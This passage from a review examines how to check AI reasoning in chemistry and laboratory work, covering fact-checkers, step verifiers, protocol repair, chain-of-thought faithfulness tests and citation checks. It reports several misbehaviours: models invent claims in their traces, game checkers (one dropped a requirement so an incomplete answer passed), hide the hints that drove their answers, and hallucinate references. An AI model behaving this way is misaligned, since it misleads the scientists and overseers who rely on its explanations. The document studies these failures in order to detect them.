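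A correct answer can follow a false claim if the model doesn't use the claim. Li and colleagues tested this on Chem-R by taking correct answers, changing part of the text before each one, and having the model answer again.

| Correct answers tested | Change | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,950, from three tasks | Group names in the trace replaced with synonyms | 2.3% |
| | Group names in the trace replaced with wrong ones | 7% |
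| | Whole trace replaced with another molecule's | About 30% |
| 669 with both results available | Group names in the trace replaced with wrong ones | 5.1% |
| | Group name in the input replaced with a wrong one | 41.3% |
| Those whose trace contains a SMILES draft | Group names in the trace replaced with wrong ones | 5.7% |
| | SMILES draft replaced with a wrong structure | 11.4% |

The 669 paired answers give the cleanest comparison. Wrong names in the trace spoiled 34 of them, and a wrong name in the input spoiled 276 (41.3%). The two changes are not quite equivalent, because when the description changes, the original molecule is no longer the right answer and a model that follows instructions should write something else. The 41.3% is therefore best read as a control. It shows that the model responds to the names of functional groups, which makes it more striking that the same names had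 so little effect in its own trace. The pattern held for the other models tested, with 1–11% of answers spoiled through the trace and 16–78% through the input.

The trace as a whole still mattered, since replacing it spoiled about 30% of the answers. The SMILES drafts, the pieces of structure that Chem-R writes while it works, partly explain this. A draft for N-benzylbenzamide might contain `C(=O)NCC1=CC=CC=C1`, which is the whole molecule except for one ring. Replacing a draft with a valid but wrong structure spoiled twice as many answers as replacing the group names. In 77% of the traces with drafts, the complete answer never appeared, so the model could not have copied it from the trace. A wrong draft still spoiled 11.5% of the answers in those cases.

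Li and colleagues conclude that the trace serves as a scratchpad. The model uses some of the structures written there, but much of the readable explanation has little effect on the answer. The scratchpad's form varies between models. ChemDFM-R wrote a SMILES draft in only 8% of its correct traces and seems to rely more on names and positions. The tests don't show whether other kinds of claim, such as those about mechanism or selectivity, affect the answer.

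Given this result, a fact-checking program should check the drafts as well as the sentences. Having the model deliberately include structures in its reasoning would make this easier. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) presents such a model, SciReasoner, which mixes sentences with SMILES fragments. In one example, it cuts the C–O bond of an ester and checks each piece for the expected group. RDKit can check every fragment in such a trace.

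### Why rewards for answers leave fabrication in place

ChemMAS's training paid the same for a correct verdict whether the reason was sound or invented. Li and colleagues state the general problem. If training rewards only the answer, the model tries to maximise

J = E[r(A, y)]

where A is the model's answer, y is the correct one, r is the reward and E is the average over prompts and attempts. The trace does not appear in the formula. Two models that give each answer with the same probability therefore earn the same reward, even if one of them never fabricates and the other does so in every trace.

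The near-zero correlation suggests that false claims rarely lead to wrong answers, so training on answers probably does little to discourage fabrication, even indirectly. Chem-R's history is consistent with this. Its base model fabricated 34.7% of the groups it named. Training on worked chemistry examples reduced that to 22.1%, and reinforcement learning on answers alone then left it at 22.6%.

Li and colleagues then continued Chem-R's training with a reward that includes the fact-checker:

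r = 0.1 · format + 0.4 · answer · [ER = 0] + 0.4 · (1 − H/100) + 0.2 · grounded

The bracket equals 1 if the checker finds no fabrication and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer earns nothing for being correct when its trace contains an invented group. H is an overall hallucination score, in which ER has a weight of 0.25. The last term rewards the model for naming real groups:

grounded = 2 · min(v, 5)/5 · v/(v + f)

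where v is the number of verified groups and f is the number of fabricated ones. It stops growing at five verified groups, and repeats don't count, so the model can't collect reward by padding the trace.

For example, a correct description-to-molecule answer with five real groups, no fabrication and H = 0 scores 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3. If the trace also names one group that isn't there, the answer term disappears and the total falls to about 0.82. A wrong answer with a clean trace and five real groups can score almost 0.9. A wrong answer with a clean trace can therefore score higher than a correct answer with one false claim, which is strange for a tool that proposes molecules. In practice, Li and colleagues found no measurable loss of task performance.

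The new model, Chem-R-Faithful, fabricated 4.3% of the groups it named, down from 22.6%. Between 84% and 91% of its traces were clean, depending on the task type. This is the study's best evidence that a model's reasoning in words need not contain false claims.

The model may also have learned a shortcut during training. The share of responses in which the complete answer appears inside the trace rose from 14% to 22%. A model that writes its molecule first and then lists the groups in it will satisfy the checker, whether or not the molecule is right. The intervention results are consistent with this. Among answers with a SMILES draft, replacing the group names with wrong ones spoiled 5.7% for Chem-R and 1.8% for Chem-R-Faithful, while replacing the draft spoiled 11.4% for Chem-R and 31.9% for Chem-R-Faithful. The comparison is rough because the two models' sets of answers differ, but it suggests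 that the sentences became more accurate without becoming more important to the answer, which is less than the name "Faithful" implies.

One author checked 257 extracted claims and confirmed 249, or about 97%, but nobody measured how many claims the extractor misses. It doesn't count false statements phrased in words that its library lacks. This matters most for Chem-R-Faithful, because the same extractor supplied both its reward and its final score. If training had taught the model to put its false claims in unfamiliar words, the measured rate would still have fallen. The 3% extraction error is also small compared with 22.6% but not with 4.3%, so some of the remaining fabrications may be the extractor's mistakes.

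Chem-R-Faithful comes from a single training run on one family of models. The four original models have between 8 and 24 billion parameters, so a team using a frontier model can't assume that its traces contain the same share of invented functional groups.

### Checking every step

Correct answers also often come with faulty steps in ChemCoTBench-V2, Guo and colleagues' benchmark of larger models. The eight models were right 86.9% of the time when judging whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule, but only 29.9% of their traces agreed with the reference at every step.

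Li and colleagues search free text for claims, so they find only those that match their library. The template in ChemCoTBench-V2 puts claims in known places, so the program can find them and report which step failed. For a predicted product, it checks, among other things, that the stated functional groups occur in the reactants, that the mechanism suits the type of reaction, and that the declared new bond matches the difference between reactants and product. In the benzylamine reaction, the new bond joins carbon to nitrogen. A trace that declared a new carbon–oxygen bond would fail at that step, even if the model then gave the correct amide.

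A laboratory can use such records to see which claims need the most attention. When models modified a molecule to improve a property, their claims about which functional group had changed were consistent about 99% of the time, but their claims to have preserved the molecule's core structure failed in 73–83% of cases. Results also vary widely between models. When models had to extract a molecule's ring skeleton, 88.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces passed every check that needs no reference, while no other model exceeded 24%. A group should therefore measure error rates on the model it uses.

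The step checker also makes mistakes. Three chemists independently judged the steps in a sample of 300, and the checker agreed with their majority verdict 87.4% of the time, close to the 90.1% rate at which the chemists agreed with one another. Most disagreements arose in tasks with several acceptable routes, such as ranking conditions or planning a synthesis. When a claim in one of these tasks doesn't match the reference, a chemist should review it before it is discarded.

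In *MolLean*, Li and Bian (2026) go further and make the model reason on an actual molecular structure. Each step is an operation, such as adding an atom or breaking a bond. A program written largely in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, accepts the step or rejects it with a reason. Lean can decide some claims from the structure alone, such as the number of carbons. For others, such as a score for how drug-like a molecule is, it has to test the claim against a value requested from RDKit. The record separates the two kinds of claims, so a reader can tell which ones depend on an outside calculation.

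In one of their cases, involving acyl chloride chemistry, the model formed a new bond to the acyl carbon before breaking the bond to chlorine. This would have given the carbon five bonds, so the program rejected the step. The model then made both changes in one operation and got the correct product. In the usual mechanism, however, the new bond does form first, and the carbon–oxygen double bond opens to make room for it. A trace can therefore pass every check on its bonds without describing how the reaction happens.

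Qwen3.6-27B predicted reaction products with 35.0% accuracy using ordinary reasoning and 62.8% when it could use the feedback to revise rejected traces up to eight times. But on the same 3,300 descriptions that Li and colleagues used, 1,533 of the 2,608 final traces that passed every check led to the wrong molecule. In one case the model first proposed the right salt, and the program rejected it because its two parts weren't connected. The model then dropped the chloride, along with its own requirement to count it, and the incomplete answer passed.

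Repeated revision can also teach a model to satisfy the checker without making its answers much more accurate. In a task that involved proposing starting materials, the share of accepted traces rose from 57.4% after two revisions to 88.2% after eight, while accuracy rose only from 20.4% to 20.8%. A group that lets a model revise its rationale should keep the rejected versions and check that no requirement has disappeared between revisions.

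None of these programs can predict which of two reactive groups will react. Suppose the amine were 4-(aminomethyl)phenol, which also has an –OH group that can attack an acyl chloride. Structure matching would confirm both groups, and the atoms would balance whichever one reacted. *SureRoute* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the company XtalPi, describes a rule-based checker that flags proposed reactions with competing sites, doubtful selectivity or no plausible mechanism, and looks for similar reactions in the literature. On 350 industrial targets, 4.6% of the system's first choices had such a fault, a quarter to a sixth of the rate for three frontier models. The paper leaves the details of the rules to a separate report, so outsiders can't yet judge which faults the checker misses. Its flags are still useful for deciding which claims need a literature search (covered in a later section)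 or an experiment.

### Checking a laboratory protocol

Protocols contain quantities, temperatures and dependencies between steps that can be checked, although they have no single structure to match. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for faults in a written protocol before converting it into instructions for people and robots. One agent finds a suspected fault and proposes the smallest repair. The system then compares the repaired text with the original to check that the fault is gone and everything else is intact. If the repair fails, the agent tries again, up to 12 times. Each accepted change comes with a record of the problem, the evidence and the correction.

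For the tests, Li, Zhou and colleagues introduced one fault into each of 2,000 sound protocols. The table gives the results for the strongest version of the system, which draws on lessons from 400 earlier repairs.

| Fault | Example | Type of fault identified | Repair score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | No step to stop the labelling reaction before the cells are washed | 93.8% | 44.4 |
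| Wrong value or reagent | Incubation at 4 °C in place of 37 °C | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Steps that disagree | Reagents for a different number of samples than prepared | 66.8% | 72.4 |
| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount of buffer" in place of 500 µL | 64.2% | 35.3 |

The system was much better at detecting a missing step than at supplying it. Vague instructions pose a different problem, because the rest of the protocol may not contain the information needed to recover the 500 µL. Under its own rules, the system should leave such a gap for a person to resolve. But an unresolved fault scores 0, so the scoring may penalise the behaviour a laboratory would want.

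On 259 faulty protocols written by student teams for iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, the same version identified 76.8% of the faults and scored 55.5 for its repairs. The underlying model alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified 43.6% and scored 39.5. The advantage carries over to mistakes people really made, which is encouraging. But every protocol in both sets contained a fault, so the results don't measure how often the system would "correct" a sound one. A laboratory could measure this by running the system on a few dozen protocols that already work.

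Two language models graded the repairs. Biologists independently scored 30% of the responses, and their average scores differed from the models' by less than two points. This supports the models' average scores, but individual grades could still differ from the biologists', with the higher and lower ones canceling out.

LabCompiler labels a protocol "verified" when it passes these checks, meaning that the system found no remaining faults of the kinds it checks for. Li, Zhou and colleagues state that the label is neither a proof of scientific correctness nor a laboratory validation, and they report no wet-lab outcomes.

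After the text checks, the system translates suitable steps into code and tests the code against each device's limits, using a simulator where one exists. Of the steps that experts had marked for automation, 63.3% produced code that passed. Passing shows only that the machine can run the code. An incubator that works from 4 to 50 °C will accept a setting of 4 °C even when the correct one is 37 °C, so the system has to check the protocol's content first.

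Simulation is more useful for physical mistakes. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) require every generated protocol to pass through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the laboratory that models how the robots move. It can reveal that an arm can't reach a plate, or that the protocol puts a plate into a device before opening it. The system sends such errors back to the model for correction before anything moves in the real laboratory. For the benzylamine reaction, a digital twin could confirm that a robot can add triethylamine to every well in the right order, but it wouldn't detect that a protocol named a base that doesn't work.

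## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the recommendation

Even if every claim in the triethylamine rationale passes its checks, the model may have chosen the base because a user mentioned it or because it is the usual choice. The model could write the same rationale in any of these cases, so reading it more closely won't show what drove the choice. Researchers therefore use intervention tests, which change one input or one stated reason and check whether the answer changes. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), if a model depends on a step in its reasoning, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way.

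| Test | What the tester does | In the triethylamine case |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Adds a cue that changes the answer, then looks for the cue in the rationale | Mention that a colleague prefers potassium carbonate |
| Trace edit | Changes a stated reason and lets the model continue | Replace "HCl forms" with "no acid forms" |
| Prediction | Has an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case, with and without the rationale | Would the model still add triethylamine if the mixture had two equivalents of benzylamine? |

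### Planted hints

A hint test needs only the ability to send prompts, so a laboratory can run one on almost any model.

1. Ask which base to use and record the answer, say triethylamine.
2. Ask again, adding that a senior colleague thinks it should be potassium carbonate.
3. If the answer changes to potassium carbonate, check whether the rationale gives the colleague's opinion as a reason. If the answer stays the same, set the case aside.
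4. Over many questions, report the share of changed answers whose rationales admit the hint.

If the new rationale mentions only that potassium carbonate is cheap and easy to filter off, it has left out what changed the recommendation.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, finding that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews this work and extends the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, including 198 graduate-level science questions, once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of changed answers in which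 the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was someone's opinion, probably the most common kind in a laboratory, the average was 53.9%.

The result also depends on whether the tester reads the reasoning trace or only the final answer. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in their output. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter. Either way, a researcher who reads only the final rationale will miss most of the admissions, so a laboratory should save the trace when the provider makes it available.

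In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three closed models from 2025 on 100 medical exam questions. They added a hint to each question stating that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 then chose the wrong option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%, although each had answered at least 86% of the original questions correctly. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other models' almost never did. Because the hint presented the option as correct, some of these wrong answers were ordinary compliance with the prompt. But a clinician reading most of the explanations would have had no sign that the answer came from the hint. Claude followed the wrong hints about as often as the other models, even though it mentioned them more often.

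Models may also be less likely to acknowledge helpful hints than harmful ones. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young describes, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most of what chemists tell a model about their plans is meant to help, so the model's rationale may not mention that information even when it influenced the recommendation.

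Hint tests detect only the influences that researchers plant. A model that always discloses the influence of a colleague's opinion may still choose triethylamine out of habit and give HCl as the reason. The tests also work only when the hint changes the model's answers. Afolabi and colleagues tried a subtler cue, three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. The models wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of the cases that followed, so there was almost no influence to disclose.

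An unmentioned hint is also weaker evidence than it seems. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a trace compresses a much larger computation, so it always leaves something out. They argue that many traces flagged as unfaithful are merely incomplete. To test this, they sampled 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers that followed the hint would mention it:

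faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled answers that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mention it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 5 of 20 such answers mention the hint, the chance that at least one of four drawn from them mentions it is 0.72. When the hint was attributed to a professor, this chance reached about 0.9 with sixteen answers for one small model, Gemma-3-4b, but stayed below 0.5 for two other small models. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or visual marks.

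This result shows that Gemma can mention the professor, not that it usually does. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its answers would also have about a 0.9 chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen attempts, and a chemist normally reads only one rationale. Zaman and Srivastava's other finding is more persuasive. They analyzed how the hint affected the answer and found that part of its effect could pass through a trace that never mentioned it. For example, the colleague's preference might lead the model to write that potassium carbonate is easy to filter off, and that sentence might then influence the choice. The rationale would be incomplete because it left out the colleague's preference, but it would still give a reason that contributed to the recommendation.

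### Edits to the reasons

Lanham and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2023. They cut Claude models' reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answers changed. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. The previous section described the same method applied to chemical traces, where wrong functional-group names seldom changed an answer. This method requires control over the trace, which providers of closed models often don't allow.

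Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, adapts the method to agents. A model rewrites one step so that it contradicts the original, and the agent continues from there, writing all later steps afresh. Another model then rates how similar the new answer a* is to the original answer a, on a scale from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

where S is the similarity. If the agent changed its answer from "add triethylamine" to "no base needed", S would be near 0 and φ near 1. If a strong edit leaves the answer nearly the same, Khanzadeh counts a violation. An agent based on GPT-4o had violation rates of 96% on science questions, 92% on general knowledge and 20% on mathematics. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the reasoning is largely for show.

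That conclusion goes too far, because agents often corrected the planted error. In one case, Khanzadeh inserted a denial that humans cause global warming, and the agent's final answer hardly changed. Or suppose a tester writes "no acid forms" into the benzylamine trace. If the model replies "but the chloride leaves with a hydrogen, so HCl does form" and recommends triethylamine, it would count as unfaithful, even though it used the reason the tester was examining. Testers should therefore count corrections separately. The experiment is also limited because Khanzadeh edited only the first step and used one older model. The reported overall violation rate of 77% comes from 30 traces, although the set-up describes 500 questions.

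For closed models, a tester can edit the question instead. Afolabi and colleagues had each model list up to five reasoning steps and quote the part of the medical question that supported each one. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This suggests that individual quotations were rarely decisive, but it doesn't show that the models ignored them. In one question, an infant has recurrent infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, all of which point to the same syndrome. A good doctor would keep the diagnosis if any one of these findings were missing. A tester has to remove several quotations together to detect such overlap.

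Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, and interpret this as a likely sign of unfaithfulness. But ChatGPT initially answered only about eight of the 100 questions incorrectly, so its correction rate is based on very few cases. For Claude and Gemini, the difference could be due to chance.

### Why not the other reagent?

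A chemist may care more about why the model rejected DIPEA than about why a base is necessary. Rastogi (2026) tests such reasons in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* A small open model chooses between films or people from short profiles, then names an option it ruled out and a fact missing from that option's profile. Rastogi adds a sentence supplying the fact and asks again. As a control, Rastogi adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. Rastogi also adds each sentence separately to the profile of an option the model never mentioned.

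In about 380 cases from three models, the model switched to the rejected runner-up 25 times when given the missing fact but not when given an irrelevant sentence, and 7 times the other way round. This is some evidence that the stated reasons mattered, but a second group of three models gave 10 and 6, which could be chance. The clearest result was that, with six options, an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when it was added to the runner-up's profile than to the profile of an option the rationale had not mentioned (36 cases against 9). Almost any change to the runner-up's profile can therefore disturb a close decision, so a test without the irrelevant-sentence control would overstate the role of the reason. About 32% of the specific rejections also listed a fact as missing when it was in the profile.

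The design suits laboratory recommendations, although Rastogi's questions aren't about chemistry. Suppose the model's stated reason for rejecting DIPEA is that it found no reported yield with a similar amine. The tester can add the record with the 86% yield and ask again, then repeat the test with an irrelevant sentence about DIPEA in place of the record. If only the record changes the recommendation, the stated reason probably had some influence.

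### Predicting the next answer

A faithful rationale should also help a reader foresee what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a measurement:

1. A model classifies a case and explains its answer. For example, it decides from a short description whether a patient has heart disease.
2. The tester finds a similar case in the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
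3. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts how the first model will classify the similar case.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The first model classifies the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The result is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

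If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 78%, the NSG is 0.08/0.30, or about 0.27, meaning the explanations provided 27% of the possible improvement. An NSG of 1 means they make every prediction correct, and a negative value means they lower the predictor's accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving a company, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. In roughly 5–15% of cases, the explanation was highly misleading, meaning it led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

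| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

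In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 gave a highly misleading explanation. A car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The first explanation was coherent, and checking its facts would not have revealed the problem.

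Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But other models' explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on such knowledge and may come from criteria the models share.

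Some of the benefit also comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they guessed too often that a small change to the case would change the answer. Explanations reduced this error for all five predictors. The strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones. Bad explanations are only part of the reason scores fall below 100%. Qwen 3 32B sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8%.

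The gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Each task is a choice between two answers based on a short list of features, whereas a recommended laboratory procedure has many parts and often several good versions. Mayne and colleagues say that extending the measure to free text is an open problem.

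A laboratory can avoid part of this problem by asking about one decision at a time, such as whether to add a separate base. Someone who believes the HCl rationale would expect the model to omit triethylamine when a second equivalent of benzylamine is available to capture the acid, but a model that simply pairs acyl chlorides with triethylamine would keep it. The laboratory needs many such variations. If colleagues predict 14 of 20 answers correctly without the rationales and 16 with them, the NSG is 0.33, but two extra correct predictions could easily be luck.

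Who makes the predictions also matters. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that did not affect the model's answer. The study used an older model and few participants, so the exact gain may not carry over. A laboratory that runs a prediction test should record confidence as well as accuracy, because a rationale that raises confidence but not accuracy does harm.

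### Where the measures disagree

The same test can give very different results depending on how it is graded. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, graded the 10,276 changed answers from the hint experiment in three ways. A keyword search found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. A keyword search followed by a panel of three model judges gave 82.6%, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet's grading.

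The gap was widest when the hint was someone's opinion. The panel method found an admission in 97.3% of these cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. The two agreed on 56.5% of the cases, barely more than the 53.7% expected by chance at these rates. In 883 cases only the panel method found an admission, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. The results differ because the keywords detect any mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet was supposed to decide whether the hint served as a reason. For example, "My colleague suggests potassium carbonate, but let me work it out" mentions the colleague without admitting any influence. Published rates from studies with different graders are therefore not comparable. A group running its own test should grade the answers in at least two ways and read the cases where the results differ.

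Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same trace. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that had failed the hint test because they omitted the hint, and replaced each with an ellipsis. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the models were still using the traces.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, explain how this can happen. They treat faithfulness as three separate properties of a prompt P, a trace C and an answer A:

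- Sufficiency means that the trace determines the answer. The remaining uncertainty, H(A | C), is low.
- Completeness means that the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the trace is known. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity means that changing the trace changes the answer.

The trace "HCl forms, so add triethylamine" is sufficient because a reader can tell from it what the model will recommend. It is incomplete if a colleague's suggestion also influenced the choice, and unnecessary if the model would have recommended triethylamine without writing a trace. Hint tests can reveal incomplete traces and trace edits can reveal unnecessary ones, so a trace can pass one test and fail the other.

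Some measures even point in the wrong direction. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic measures with human labels on about 1,300 traces. One common measure removes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer:

score = (1/T) Σᵢ |P(a | trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|

where T is the number of steps and a is the answer. A high score is supposed to indicate a faithful trace. But among correct answers, traces that people had labelled faithful averaged 0.23, while those labelled post-hoc averaged 0.41. The likely reason is that a model that can solve the problem can also fill in a missing step. If someone deletes "HCl forms", a model that understands the reaction can work it out again, so its answer stays the same. Jia and colleagues had a similar result. They compared two models, one of which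 admitted hints 89.4% of the time and the other 54.3%. A measure based on hiding the trace ranked the less open model as more faithful.

Angdembay and colleagues also found that 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful had led to wrong answers. On wrong answers, none of the automatic measures was detectably better than guessing at telling unfaithful traces from honest mistakes. A model judge did better. When it compared a faithful trace with an unfaithful one, it rated the unfaithful one as more suspicious 83% of the time when the answers were correct and 68% when they were wrong. The tests are therefore weakest when the recommendation is bad, which is when a laboratory would most want to know what went wrong. The human labels are also limited, because the annotators probably knew which answers were correct and couldn't directly see from a trace what had produced the answer.

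Sun warns that training a model to score better on one of these measures may not improve its scores on others. A higher score on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's rationales are more faithful in general. When a developer claims that a system gives faithful explanations, a buyer should ask which test the system passed and on what tasks.

### Does faithfulness matter if the claims check out?

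A group might skip these measures because they agree so poorly and people can check the claims directly. If HCl forms and a close precedent gave a 95% yield, those are good reasons to try triethylamine, however the model arrived at it. We likewise accept a mathematical proof without asking how its author thought of it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* treats the validity of a trace as a separate question from its faithfulness. For one inexpensive reaction, validity matters more. The group can also run the reaction, which tests the recommendation more directly than any study of the model.

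One objection is that true claims may not settle the choice. The HCl claim, for example, supports DIPEA just as well. Readers also can't check an influence that the rationale leaves out. Suppose the model recommended triethylamine because the user had mentioned having a bottle of it. Every stated claim could still be true, and the chemist would have no reason to suspect that the model had chosen triethylamine for convenience over a better base.

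The objection is stronger when a group wants to use the system for many reactions. Suppose the model recommends triethylamine for 200 amides and the group tries ten of them successfully. A model that considers how fragile each acyl chloride is may recommend something else for the isoxazole compound mentioned earlier, with which tertiary amines did less well, while one that only matches acyl chlorides with triethylamine won't. The ten successes don't show which kind of model the group has unless one of them involved a fragile compound. A faithful rationale would show this, and so where to expect trouble.

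Someone who thinks checks are enough could reply that the group should have included fragile compounds among the ten. That is the better solution when chemists know which cases are difficult and can test them. The disagreement depends largely on whether a group can identify the likely failures in advance. For a familiar reaction it often can, and faithfulness adds little. Knowing what the model relies on is much more valuable when the chemistry is unfamiliar or the protocol takes weeks to run.

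For that purpose, the prediction test is the most relevant of the three because it measures whether rationales help people predict the model's behaviour. But its score is an average, so a good score doesn't show whether a particular rationale is misleading. The test also doesn't measure whether the chemist can recognise a bad recommendation. A rationale may make it clear that the model will recommend triethylamine for the isoxazole compound, but the chemist still has to know that this base is a poor choice there.

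## Checking the cited sources

Suppose the model recommends dichloromethane and triethylamine, "which captures the HCl", and cites the morpholine procedure. A chemist can ask four separate questions about that citation.

| Question | How to check | For the morpholine procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in an index or open the link | Yes |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Compare the passage with each claim separately | Yes for the solvent, no for what the base does |
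| Did the model rely on it? | Change or remove the passage and ask again | Unknown until someone runs the test |
| Does the wider literature agree? | Search for other results, including failures | Yes on the need for a base, less clearly on triethylamine |

Checking that a cited source exists takes seconds, and checking that it supports the claim takes minutes. Testing whether the model relied on the source requires running the model again, and a proper literature search can take hours.

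### Does the source exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten systems gave as sources when answering research queries. They checked each link in two steps:

1. Request the page. If the server returns an error or doesn't respond, the link is dead. They made an exception for the error that usually means a site is blocking automated visitors.
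2. Look up the dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is stale. If it has none, the link counts as hallucinated.

Depending on the system, 5–18% of links were dead, and 3–13% were counted as hallucinated, meaning that they were dead and had no archived copy. For four OpenAI models, every dead link was hallucinated by this measure, which suggests that the models sometimes wrote addresses they hadn't retrieved. The archive is incomplete, however, so a dead link to a real page that was never archived would also count as hallucinated.

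Research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a single search. But one agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and hallucinated 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent hallucinated only 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight single-search models. Link quality also varied by subject. In a second set of 168,021 links from three models, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in medicine. A group should therefore measure the rate for its own system and field.

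When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them replace bad links, the share of dead links fell from 4.9–16.0% to below 1%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the method is simple enough to use with newer ones. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the checker but kept proposing links the checker had flagged, so it is safer to run the check again outside the model. The checker also couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, often because of paywalls or blocking, so someone has to open those by hand.

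A working link can still lead to the wrong paper. For references to papers, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) uses a sequence that a laboratory can copy:

1. Look up the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, in the Crossref registry. Compare the registered title, first author, year and journal with the ones the model gave.
2. If the DOI doesn't work, follow the link and take the real DOI from there.
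3. If the link fails too, search for the title.

A reference may match a real paper, cite a paper that doesn't exist, or give wrong details for a real one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a reference in which the title and conference were real but every author was wrong, and no paper in the proceedings started on the stated page. A search for the title alone would have missed these errors. The chemist can correct such a reference and still read the paper, but the errors suggest that the model wrote the reference from memory.

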